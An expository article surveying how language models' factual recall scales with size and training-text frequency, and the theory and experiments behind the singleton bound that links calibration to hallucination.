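Developers have become much better at building capable small models. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed the Densing Law, which says that capability per parameter doubles roughly every three and a half months. If the law held for facts, a new model would recall as much as a model twice its size released three and a half months earlier. In Li's analysis of 100 models, doubling the size raises recall by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, so recall at a fixed size would rise by 1.29 points a month, or about 15 points a year.

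Li tested this on the 100 models, released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, recall rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to +0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and far below the Densing Law's prediction.

The data are still consistent with slow progress. The top of the interval is 4 points a year, almost as much as a model would gain from doubling in size. When Li left out the six models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.2 points a month, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Recall per parameter may be improving, but much more slowly than other abilities.

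On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, scores for models of a given size rose by about 2 points a month, or about 24 points a year. Size explained 52% of the variation in GPQA scores among 30 models, compared with 90% for Li's test on the same models. On the factual test SimpleQA, scores for models of a given size rose by only 0.03 points a month, although Li had results for just 10 models. He took the GPQA and SimpleQA scores from the developers' own publications.

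Better training can lead a model to replace many memorized special cases of a skill with a general method, which frees space. No method can replace a list of founding years, because they don't follow a rule. Li describes a model's parameters as divided among facts, procedures and language. Improvements in procedures and language can free room for more facts, but each additional fact still takes just as many bits.

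A model can also make up for a missing skill by working through a problem in more steps, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average and helped 18 of the 30. The gains were largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. This suggests that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored but can't retrieve directly, and doesn't help with facts it never stored.

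### What an independent check changed

The first version of Li's study attracted attention for estimating the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* and found serious errors, including a mismatch between the scoring in the code and the scoring described in Li's paper.

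That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This helped the smallest models most, because they guess more. The average score for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters was about 0.05 with the change and −0.39 without it, while the average for those above 500 billion was 0.57 with it and 0.51 without. This flattened the line between size and accuracy, so each extra point of accuracy corresponded to a bigger jump in size, and the size estimates for the best closed models rose sharply.

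Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about researchers who share a name with another researcher. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and only Greenland was counted as correct, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC take the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices to give a reliable number, and they don't offer the new estimate as the model's true size.

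Three findings held in every variation they tried: recall rises with the logarithm of size, recall at a fixed size has not noticeably improved over time, and total parameters predict recall better than active ones. They add two qualifications. The Densing Law was not meant to cover factual recall, so Li's result limits its scope but doesn't refute it. The advantage of total over active parameters as a predictor also looks larger than it is, because most of the mixture-of-experts models have similar numbers of active parameters, so that number can't account for much of the difference in their recall.

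Li accepted the criticism. He said that an AI agent and a coding assistant had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before he posted the paper. When he reran the analysis with different scoring rules and sets of models, his estimates of GPT-5.5's size ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

The figures given here come from the revised version, in which Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers. Scores can no longer fall below zero, so the disputed adjustment has no effect. Li also removed 89 questions after his own audit, leaving 1,311, and now reports a range for each closed model, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

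A coding agent also wrote the revision, and some errors remain. The text names Nemotron-70B as one of the worst outliers, with an estimated size of 490 billion parameters, but the results table gives 86 billion. The revision also lists Dan Suciu as a highly cited researcher whom few models recognize. Sturb and LawrenceC had pointed out that the answer key gave his field as programming languages, when his best-known work is on databases, so the models may have been right.

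### Weaknesses that remain

The test scores refusals the same as wrong answers, so a model that often declines to answer can score below what it could recall. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51%. The newer model declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older one, so refusals probably explain most of the drop. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 77% with reasoning and 60% without it, using the same parameters. Li's line gives estimates of 2.2 trillion and 181 billion parameters for those two scores, while the model actually has 1.6 trillion.

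The line gives only a rough estimate of a model's size. When Li hid each open-weight model's size in turn and estimated it from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three. His 90% prediction band runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. The band is probably too narrow above 1 trillion parameters, where he had very few models of known size.

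The tiers also depend on which models Li chose as landmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on the sixth tier largely because he had put questions there because it could answer them, so he leaves the model out of the size estimates. The four smallest landmarks are all Qwen models, so a fact missing from Qwen's training text could look more obscure than it is. The hard tiers also cover a narrow range of subjects, and 43% of their questions are about computer scientists.

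### How often the training text states a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question rises strongly with the number of training documents that mention the people or things it concerns, so a model of a given size may know one founding year and not another. Accuracy on rare facts also rose with the logarithm of model size, much as in Li's later results.

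Li had no access to the models' training text, so he looked for public measures of how often a fact appears. Across 78 questions based on Wikidata, views of the relevant English Wikipedia page correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. Citation counts correlated less strongly, at about 0.58, with whether models recognized a computer scientist. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations was recognized by more than 15% of the models, but many with over 10,000 were recognized by fewer than a quarter.

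Fame helps models recall some facts about a subject more than others. For the most prominent institutions and places in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Most of the thousands of documents that mention a famous bridge give its name, but few give its opening date. Models recalled the founding years of academic journals more often than the journals' prominence would suggest, and those of towns less often. Li concludes that the number of documents containing a fact matters more than the fame of its subject. This fits the biography experiments, in which models stored more when each fact appeared more often in their training data.

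### Size and frequency in one formula

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". They used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, an index of research, as a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text. OpenAlex lists 8.6 million works on energy and 32 on rural school dropout prevention.

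The service SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, publication and identifier with the records. Correct details raised the reference's score, and details that contradicted the records lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to get a quality score from 0 to 1. The lead author co-founded SourceVerify, so his four co-authors compared its results with those of human reviewers. Its results matched the reviewers' 94% of the time, and it never marked an invented reference as real.

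The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted is

quality = σ(1.48 × log10 P + 0.46 × log10 S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 when z is very low to near 1 when z is very high.

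For a topic with a million works, the formula predicts a quality of 0.25 from a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.57 from one with 70 billion. For a topic with a thousand works, it also predicts 0.25 from the larger model. Making a model ten times larger helps about as much as choosing a topic with 1,600 times as many works. A larger literature mostly adds new papers to remember and only partly repeats the old ones, so this comparison doesn't mean that repetition matters little.

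The formula explains 60% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. When the researchers averaged each model's scores over all the topics, size explained 79% of the variation among the 16 dense models. When they added mixture-of-experts models, using total parameters as their size, it explained 71% among 28 models. The full set of 38 includes closed models of unknown size, so the researchers could use it only to test the effect of frequency. In 37 of the 38, quality was higher on topics with more works, and the median correlation was 0.55.

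Smith and colleagues favour the explanation that a model stores more facts than it has separate places for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. The model recalls the fact when its signal stands out from the interference. Their data fit this account but don't prove it, since other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

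The curve has three regions, and the models' mistakes look different in each:

- **Floor.** The smallest models produce references from a template. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave 215 references, of which 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.
- **Ramp.** Quality climbs steadily with size and frequency, and many references are real papers with some details wrong. The share that passed every check was 30% for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 63% for the one with 70 billion and 72% for the one with 405 billion.
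- **Ceiling.** Gains level off because the model already knows most of what the test can measure. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85, so the true ceiling may be higher.

Larger models also recalled less famous work. The median paper that the 8-billion-parameter Llama recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than any model they tested, but they suggest that models need many more parameters to recall rare facts.

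The study covers only scholarly references in English, and its results are correlations across models that differ in many other ways. It is also an easier test than Li's, because a model asked for any ten references can give the best-known ones.

### How much size settles

Li found that recall per parameter has barely improved in three years. This may be because models already store nearly as many facts as they can, or because developers have not tried to fit in more rare facts. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that training on the rarest facts is worth the money.

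Some individual results suggest that many models could store more facts than they do. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 75% on Li's test, while the older DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, scored 69%. This shows that a model with 671 billion parameters could score higher than DeepSeek-V3 did, though one pair of models can't establish a trend.

Models of the same size can also store different facts. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 both have 8 billion parameters. On Li's test, Llama scored 39% and Qwen3, in reasoning mode, scored 42%. When Smith and colleagues asked for scholarly references, Llama scored 0.32 and Qwen3, again in reasoning mode, scored 0.11. The most likely reason is that Llama's training text contained more scholarly references or repeated them more often.

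Even a small model can learn any particular fact. At about 9 bits each, the answers to all 1,400 of Li's questions total less than 13,000 bits and would fit into about 6,300 parameters, so a developer could easily teach them to the smallest model in the study. Small models miss the hard questions because those questions are a sample from an enormous number of equally obscure facts, more than a small model can store. A model's size limits how many facts it can store, while its training text determines which ones it learns and how close it gets to that limit. With today's general-purpose training text, a model with 8 billion parameters will lack nearly all the facts in Li's fifth tier and beyond.

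## The proof that a calibrated model errs on facts it has rarely seen

No model, however large, can store an arbitrary fact that its training text never mentions. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated base model must state falsehoods about such facts. Their proof uses a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose someone draws ten statements at random from a large source and gets fact A five times, fact B three times, and facts C and D once each. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw will be a fact other than these four. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate it, which he credited to Alan Turing, that works even though the sample contains no examples of the missing facts. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of draws. This fraction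 is called the singleton rate, and in this example it is 2/10, or 20%.

This works because the draws are random, so each of the ten can be treated as the next draw after the other nine. The C and the D would each be new, while any A or B would be a repeat. On average, the singleton rate, here two in ten, therefore equals the missing mass after nine draws, which is slightly larger than the missing mass after ten. With N draws, the average overestimate is at most 1/N.

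Ten draws give a very rough estimate, but the error shrinks quickly as the sample grows. With a million draws, there is a 99% probability that the singleton rate is within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass, however common or rare the individual facts are. This follows from a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues take from earlier statistical work.

The singleton rate is a share of all draws, not of all distinct facts. In the example, two of the four distinct facts are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20%. Kalai and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Both percentages must be shares of mentions, so that a person whose birthday comes up a thousand times counts a thousand times. A test with one question about each person would give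 obscure people more weight, and a model would probably do worse on it.

The same distinction matters as training text grows. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of the distinct items appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes. But the singleton rate can still fall, because the number of mentions usually grows faster than the number of distinct items. For example, if the number of distinct facts grew as the 0.8 power of the number of mentions, a text ten times as long would have a singleton rate only about 37% lower.

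The number of singletons indicates how many other facts are missing from the training text, and the theorem predicts errors on those missing facts. Facts C and D are singletons, so they are in the text and a model could memorize them. In practice a model often fails to store a fact after one exposure, and those failures add to the errors that the theorem predicts.

### Kalai and Vempala's bound

Kalai and Vempala consider a very simple setting. A source produces documents, each containing at most one fact. A model trains on n of these documents and then writes documents of its own, without a prompt. Let p be the distribution of facts in the source and g the distribution of statements in the model's output. F is the set of facts and H the set of plausible falsehoods, so g(H) is the probability that the model states a falsehood. With at least 99% probability,

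g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 300 × |F|/|H| − 7/√n

MF is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact estimate. Mis(g, p) is the model's miscalibration. The third term is small if there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts, and the fourth is small if there is a lot of training data. When both are small, a well-calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the singleton rate or higher.

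Miscalibration is measured over groups of statements to which the model gives about the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group's total probability in the model's output equals its total share of the source. This definition concerns whole statements, not individual words. Old "trigram" models, which chose each word from only the two before it, were calibrated word by word, but Kalai and Vempala point out that they rarely hallucinated, because most of what they wrote was gibberish.

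The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors. With errors in the text, one would expect the model to state more falsehoods.
- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts. This is true of lunches, since for every meal a person ate there are countless meals they could have eaten but didn't.
- The training text gives no clue as to which of the unseen statements are true. All of them are equally likely to be facts, and all have the same expected frequency in the source.

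The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Someone who eats the same lunch every day violates it, because a model can guess tomorrow's lunch from today's. Kalai and Vempala allow some unseen statements to be likelier than others by multiplying the third term of the bound by a factor that measures how much likelier the likeliest unseen statement is than the average one. If many people eat predictably, this factor becomes so large that the bound is useless. That is reasonable, since a model could learn their habits and would then hallucinate less.

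The proof has two steps. Suppose the missing mass is 20%. A model that only ever repeated facts from its training text would give them 100% of its output, although they make up only 80% of the source, so it would be miscalibrated. A calibrated model has to give roughly 20% of its output to statements that it has not seen. (A group may contain both seen and unseen statements, which complicates the argument, but there are so few seen statements in comparison that this makes little difference.)

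The second step shows that nearly all of this 20% goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala fix the training text, and therefore the model, then choose the truth at random from all the possibilities that fit the text. This order gives the same overall probabilities as choosing the truth first. Each unseen statement has only a tiny chance of being true, even those to which the model gives the most probability, because very few of the many unseen statements are facts. Replacing the missing mass with the singleton rate then gives the bound.

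Kalai and Vempala also show that calibration alone doesn't force a model to hallucinate much more often than this bound. Their algorithm makes a random unseen statement at the singleton rate and states a random fact from its training text the rest of the time. In the example with ten draws, it would state A, B, C and D 20% of the time each and spread the other 20% over everything it hadn't seen. It would be a bad language model, since it ignores that A is much more common than D. But it is very nearly calibrated when there is enough data, and it hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

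The bound applies separately to each type of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches might report something that appears nowhere else, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of its lunch reports. The bound should be much lower for references to books and articles, because few of them appear only once. Authors list their papers on their websites and CVs, and several indexes list them again. Yet models are notorious for inventing references, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting invented legal cases. The theorem doesn't explain these errors, but Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, because a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

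The theorem also gives no reason to expect a model to invent details when it summarizes a document it is given, since the model could in principle check every statement against the document.

### From generating answers to judging them

Kalai and Vempala's setting has no questions and no way for the model to say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang added both in their 2025 paper. They published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in *Nature*. Both versions derive the bound from a more general result, which relates generating valid statements to recognizing them.

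Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements drawn from the source and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to label each item as valid or false. Any language model can take this test. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, the model's label is "valid" when it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, and "false" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

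err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test items the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at the two kinds of labelling mistake:

- The model labels a falsehood as valid. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model gives this one a probability above 1/|E|, so when it writes, it states the falsehood more than twice as often as the falsehood appears in the test.
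- The model labels a valid statement as false. Suppose such statements make up 20% of the source. They are 10% of the test, since only half of the test comes from the source. A calibrated model gives about 20% of its output to statements below the threshold. Very little of this can go to valid ones, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. So almost the whole 20%, again twice the 10%, goes to falsehoods.

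If a model can't tell valid statements from false ones at all, it labels about half of the test wrongly, and nearly everything it writes is false. If it labels almost everything correctly, as with spelling, the bound is close to zero. The result therefore covers every kind of error, including errors about arbitrary facts.

For that case, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a fixed set of possible answers and that chance alone determines which one is correct. In the training text, some questions come up more often than others. Each time a question comes up, the text gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that the text answers exactly once, and sr is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. Their Theorem 2 states that, with at least 99% probability,

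err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has.

We can again imagine choosing the true answer after training, because if the text never answers a question, the trained model would be the same whatever the answer was. Suppose the text never gives a stranger's birthday, and the trained model labels 10 of the 365 dates as valid. The true date is equally likely to be any of the 365, so the model labels it as invalid with probability 355/365. It labels a random wrong date as valid with probability 10/365. True and wrong dates each make up half of the test, so the model's average error rate is half of 355/365 plus half of 10/365, which is exactly 1/2. The error rate would be the same if the model labeled 1 date or 300 as valid.

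The model therefore labels unanswered questions no better than a coin toss would. So err_iiv is at least about half of the missing mass, and twice err_iiv is at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

### The bound for birthdays

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20 and the training text has 100 million examples. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The third is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or 0.0146. The error rate is then at least

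0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ = 0.18 − δ

A perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, however, the third term is 0.90 and the bound falls to −0.71, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be negative.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is, with 99% probability, at most

sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

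It memorizes every answer in the training text. On any other question, it declines as often as the text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that this algorithm is calibrated at every threshold, not just the one that the theorem uses. With a singleton rate of 0.20, the two formulas give:

| Training examples | Least possible error rate if δ = 0 | Error rate the algorithm can guarantee |
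|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no information | 33% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The lower bound rises above zero at about 330,000 examples. With fewer examples, the correction terms, which allow for bad luck in sampling and loose steps in the proof, keep the bound from rising above zero, so the result doesn't mean that models trained on less text are safer. With enough data, the two columns meet at about 20%.

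The number of wrong answers also matters. For a question with only three wrong answers, the second term is 2/3, larger than any plausible singleton rate. For a yes-or-no question, random guesses are right half the time, so the algorithm's error rate is about half the singleton rate.

The training text in this setting can include "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that adding such examples would not solve most of the problem. A calibrated model declines a question as often as the text does, which may differ from how often the model lacks the answer. People who write obituaries usually know when the person was born, so a model that imitates obituaries will give a date whether or not it has seen the right one.

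### Why training keeps miscalibration small

The bound would mean little if base models had a large δ. The model gives some answers a probability above the threshold, and δ is the difference between those answers' share of the model's output and their share of the source. Anyone who can draw samples from both can estimate δ.

This is a much weaker requirement than calibration in the usual sense, which compares the two at every level of probability. The theorem therefore applies to more models.

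Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why pretraining should make δ small. Suppose answers above the threshold make up 80% of the source but 90% of the model's output. Multiplying the probability of each of these answers by 4/9, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would reduce the 90% to 80%, and the model would predict the source better.

More generally, let T be the set of answers above the threshold, and multiply their probabilities by a factor s. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of the loss described earlier over text from the source. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

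L(s) = −p(T) ln s + ln(1 − g(T) + s × g(T))

where p(T) is the share of the source above the threshold and g(T) the share of the model's output. At s = 1, the slope of this function is g(T) − p(T), and the size of that difference is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s will reduce the loss, so training has not finished. A model with enough flexibility to make an adjustment this simple should end up with a small δ.

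The argument has a gap, because it uses the average loss over the whole source, while a developer can only minimize the loss on a finite training text. A model that repeated its training text word for word would have a very low loss on that text and would state no falsehoods. But it would give no probability to the unseen 20% of the source, so it would be badly miscalibrated. Whether a real base model has a small δ is therefore partly an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This is only indirect evidence, since the theorem concerns answers a model writes itself. They also cite experiments that largely support the predicted relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

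### Where the number of parameters comes in

The formula for arbitrary facts contains the singleton rate, the number of wrong answers, the number of training examples and the miscalibration, but not the number of parameters. The theorem holds for any algorithm that turns training examples into a model, even one with unlimited memory. The algorithm that achieves 20% in the birthday example already remembers every birthday in its training text, so more parameters would not improve it.

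This gives a reason why very large models can still make up birthdays. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai are consistent with the theorem but don't test it. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the training text contained the right date, and the theorem may not apply to this model because it had also gone through post-training.

Size does matter for facts that are in the training text but that the model has failed to store. Kalai and colleagues treat these as errors of a "poor model" and give a separate bound:

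err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

G is the set of labelling rules that a given type of model could produce with any parameters and any threshold. opt(G) is the lowest rate of labelling mistakes among those rules. |V_c| is the number of valid answers to question c, including "I don't know". If even the best rule in G labels many answers wrongly, every calibrated model of that type must make many errors, however much text it was trained on.

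Their example is a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of..." with "his mind". The model predicts the next word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences, so it can't distinguish them and must get at least half of the endings wrong. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that used more of the preceding words would not make this mistake.

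Limited storage should have a similar effect. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can hold 2 million bits, while the birthdays of a billion people take 8.5 billion bits. No setting of its parameters could label most of those dates correctly. But neither version of the paper calculates opt(G) for a model with a given number of parameters, so this bound doesn't yet show how the error rate depends on size.

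Kalai and colleagues use the poor-model bound to explain invented references. Few references are singletons, so a database filled from the same training text would return the right titles. They conclude that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. A base model can therefore get a fact wrong either because it didn't store the fact from its training text or because the text didn't contain it. A larger model may store more of the facts in the text, but it can't learn those that are missing.

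### How a model that abstains avoids the bound

A model that has memorized every birthday in its training text and outputs "I don't know" for everyone else never gives a wrong date. Because of δ, this does not contradict the theorem.

Suppose again that the missing mass is 20% and that the training text always gives a date. The model assigns probability 1 to "I don't know" for every person it has not seen, so everything it writes is above the threshold. But only 80% of the source is above the threshold, because the model assigns zero probability to the true birthdays of the unseen people. So δ is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate of 0.20 and leaves a bound of zero.

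Pretraining pushes a model away from this behaviour, because the loss is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a date that occurs. Assigning equal probability to each of the 365 dates makes the loss much lower, so pretraining favours a model that guesses.

The abstaining model is miscalibrated only in the sense that it doesn't give each answer as often as the source does. Its estimates of how likely its answers are to be right can still be perfectly accurate. Kalai and colleagues write in the *Nature* paper that aligned models (those that developers have trained further to behave as intended) should be poorly calibrated. They mean that these models should stop imitating how often each answer appears in text, not that they should misjudge how likely their answers are to be right.

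### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala warned against reading their theorem as support for the common claim that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues go further and argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only questions that are in its database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, or that its calculator can solve, such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

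This example refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate. But the system answers only a fixed list of questions and simple calculations, so the example leaves open how useful a system can be if it never makes an error. "Only for base models" is also slightly too strong, because the theorem implies errors only for base models that are well calibrated.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli use the theory of computation to prove a broader claim, that every computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that numbers all the models and constructs a set of correct answers that contradicts the first model on one question, the second model on another, and so on, so that every model gets something wrong.

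Such a proof doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on questions people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that even if a model must err on infinitely many inputs, a suitable algorithm and enough good training data can make the probability of meeting one of them as small as one likes. The paper concludes that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a limit of computation. This is consistent with the singleton bound, which also falls as the training text covers more of the source. For rare personal facts, however, enough data may mean a text that mentions nearly everybody.

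The result of Xu and colleagues also assumes that the model has to answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers systems that may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". A system that always declines never hallucinates, so he asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. He shows that no computer program that always finishes can say "yes" to every statement that is provable in a standard formal theory of arithmetic and "no" to every statement that is disprovable in it. The "yes" answers of such a program would separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, and logicians proved long ago that no program can do this. A program that always finishes and never errs must therefore decline some questions that have a definite answer.

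Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often real models hallucinate. The result also depends on the subject. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can in principle answer every question correctly. Birthdays are even easier, since any finite list of them can be stored in a table. The theory of computation therefore doesn't explain why models make up birthdays.

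Another line of research studies the tension between avoiding errors and producing a wide range of statements. It began with Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), whose work Das and Srivastava (2026) summarize in *Innovation*. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether an algorithm that sees only valid examples from an unknown language, with no feedback on its mistakes, can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. They proved that it can, even though it was already known that such an algorithm can't always identify the language.

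For example, suppose the examples are 4, 8 and 16, and the language could be either the even numbers or the multiples of 4. An algorithm that produces only multiples of 4, such as 12 and 20, will be correct in both cases, but if the language is the even numbers, it will never produce 6. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas study this loss of variety, known as mode collapse. Kalai and colleagues summarize this research as showing that, for many classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

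*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) drops the requirement that errors eventually stop and limits only how often they occur. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can stop making errors, but one can make them so rarely that their share approaches zero. Algorithms can handle more collections if a higher error rate is allowed, but for some collections no rate below 100% is achievable. So even in this idealized setting, whether hallucination is inevitable depends on what the model has to learn. These theorems assume an endless supply of examples and languages with a structure to discover, whereas the singleton bound applies to a finite text and facts with no structure.

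Das and Srivastava ask whether a model in Kalai and Vempala's setting could avoid hallucinating by being miscalibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement not in its training text. Under the same assumptions about facts, they prove that almost all of this probability goes to false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated. Suppose there are a million facts among a billion plausible statements. Then, with 95% probability, at least about 98% of the model's new statements, weighted by how often it makes them, are false. Calibration matters because it forces a model to make new statements, but a miscalibrated model that makes them will hallucinate too.

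Das and Srivastava also address a weakness in the original theorem. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Without the second assumption, the theorem's correction term grows with the amount of training data until the bound becomes useless, which might suggest that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava derive a bound that avoids this problem, but it is extremely weak because it divides the missing mass by the number of facts plus one. With a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, it guarantees only that a calibrated model states a falsehood about once in every 5 million statements. Their bound based on the innovation rate is far more informative.

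In this framework, a model can avoid hallucinating entirely only if it never says anything new. This assumes that the model has no information about which new statements are true, so it doesn't apply to a new sum the model has calculated correctly or a birthday it has looked up. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's statements could also reduce hallucination while still letting it say new things.

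## Experiments that test the bound and its assumption of calibration

The singleton bound is a proved inequality, so experiments can't refute it. They can test whether real models and real text meet its assumptions, and whether miscalibration stays small enough for the bound to matter.

### Changing how many facts appear once

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) built training sets whose singleton rates they could control. They began with true facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. They then sampled 10,000 entries at random from the resulting collection. They could set the singleton rate anywhere from about 0% to 100% by adjusting the shape of the distribution.

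Their first models were bigram models, which generate each item in the list from only the item before it, so they can join the start of one fact to the end of another. Each model produced 10,000 statements. The share of false statements rose almost linearly, from about 0% when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when every fact was.

A perfectly calibrated model would have needed an error rate of nearly 100%. The lower figure is compatible with the theorem only if miscalibration made up the difference, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. So even in this simple setting, the singleton rate alone would have been a poor estimate of how often the models were wrong.

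Miao and Kearns then took four transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, and trained them further on 10,000 invented biographies. All four have fewer than a billion parameters. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies the models wrote freely, and how often the models incorrectly completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". With fewer singletons, the models learned faster, hallucinated less and completed more prompts correctly.

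This agrees with the theorem, but repetition could also explain it. Every run used the same number of training examples, so each fact in a set with fewer singletons appeared more often on average, which alone would reduce errors. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of missing facts.

Miao and Kearns also considered treating the bound as an equation, with one fixed coefficient for the singleton rate and another for miscalibration. A developer could then have predicted a model's hallucination rate from its training data. But the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they claim only a qualitative relationship among the hallucination rate, the singleton rate and miscalibration.

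### Repeating some of the training examples

Miao and Kearns repeated some training examples to disturb calibration. They didn't count the repeats as new draws, so the singleton rate stayed the same. In a bigram model, repeating an example meant adding one to the count of every pair of neighbouring items in it. Repeating 312 of 5,000 examples, about 6%, halved hallucination in some cases, and the effect was strongest when the singleton rate was high. Repeating all the examples had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

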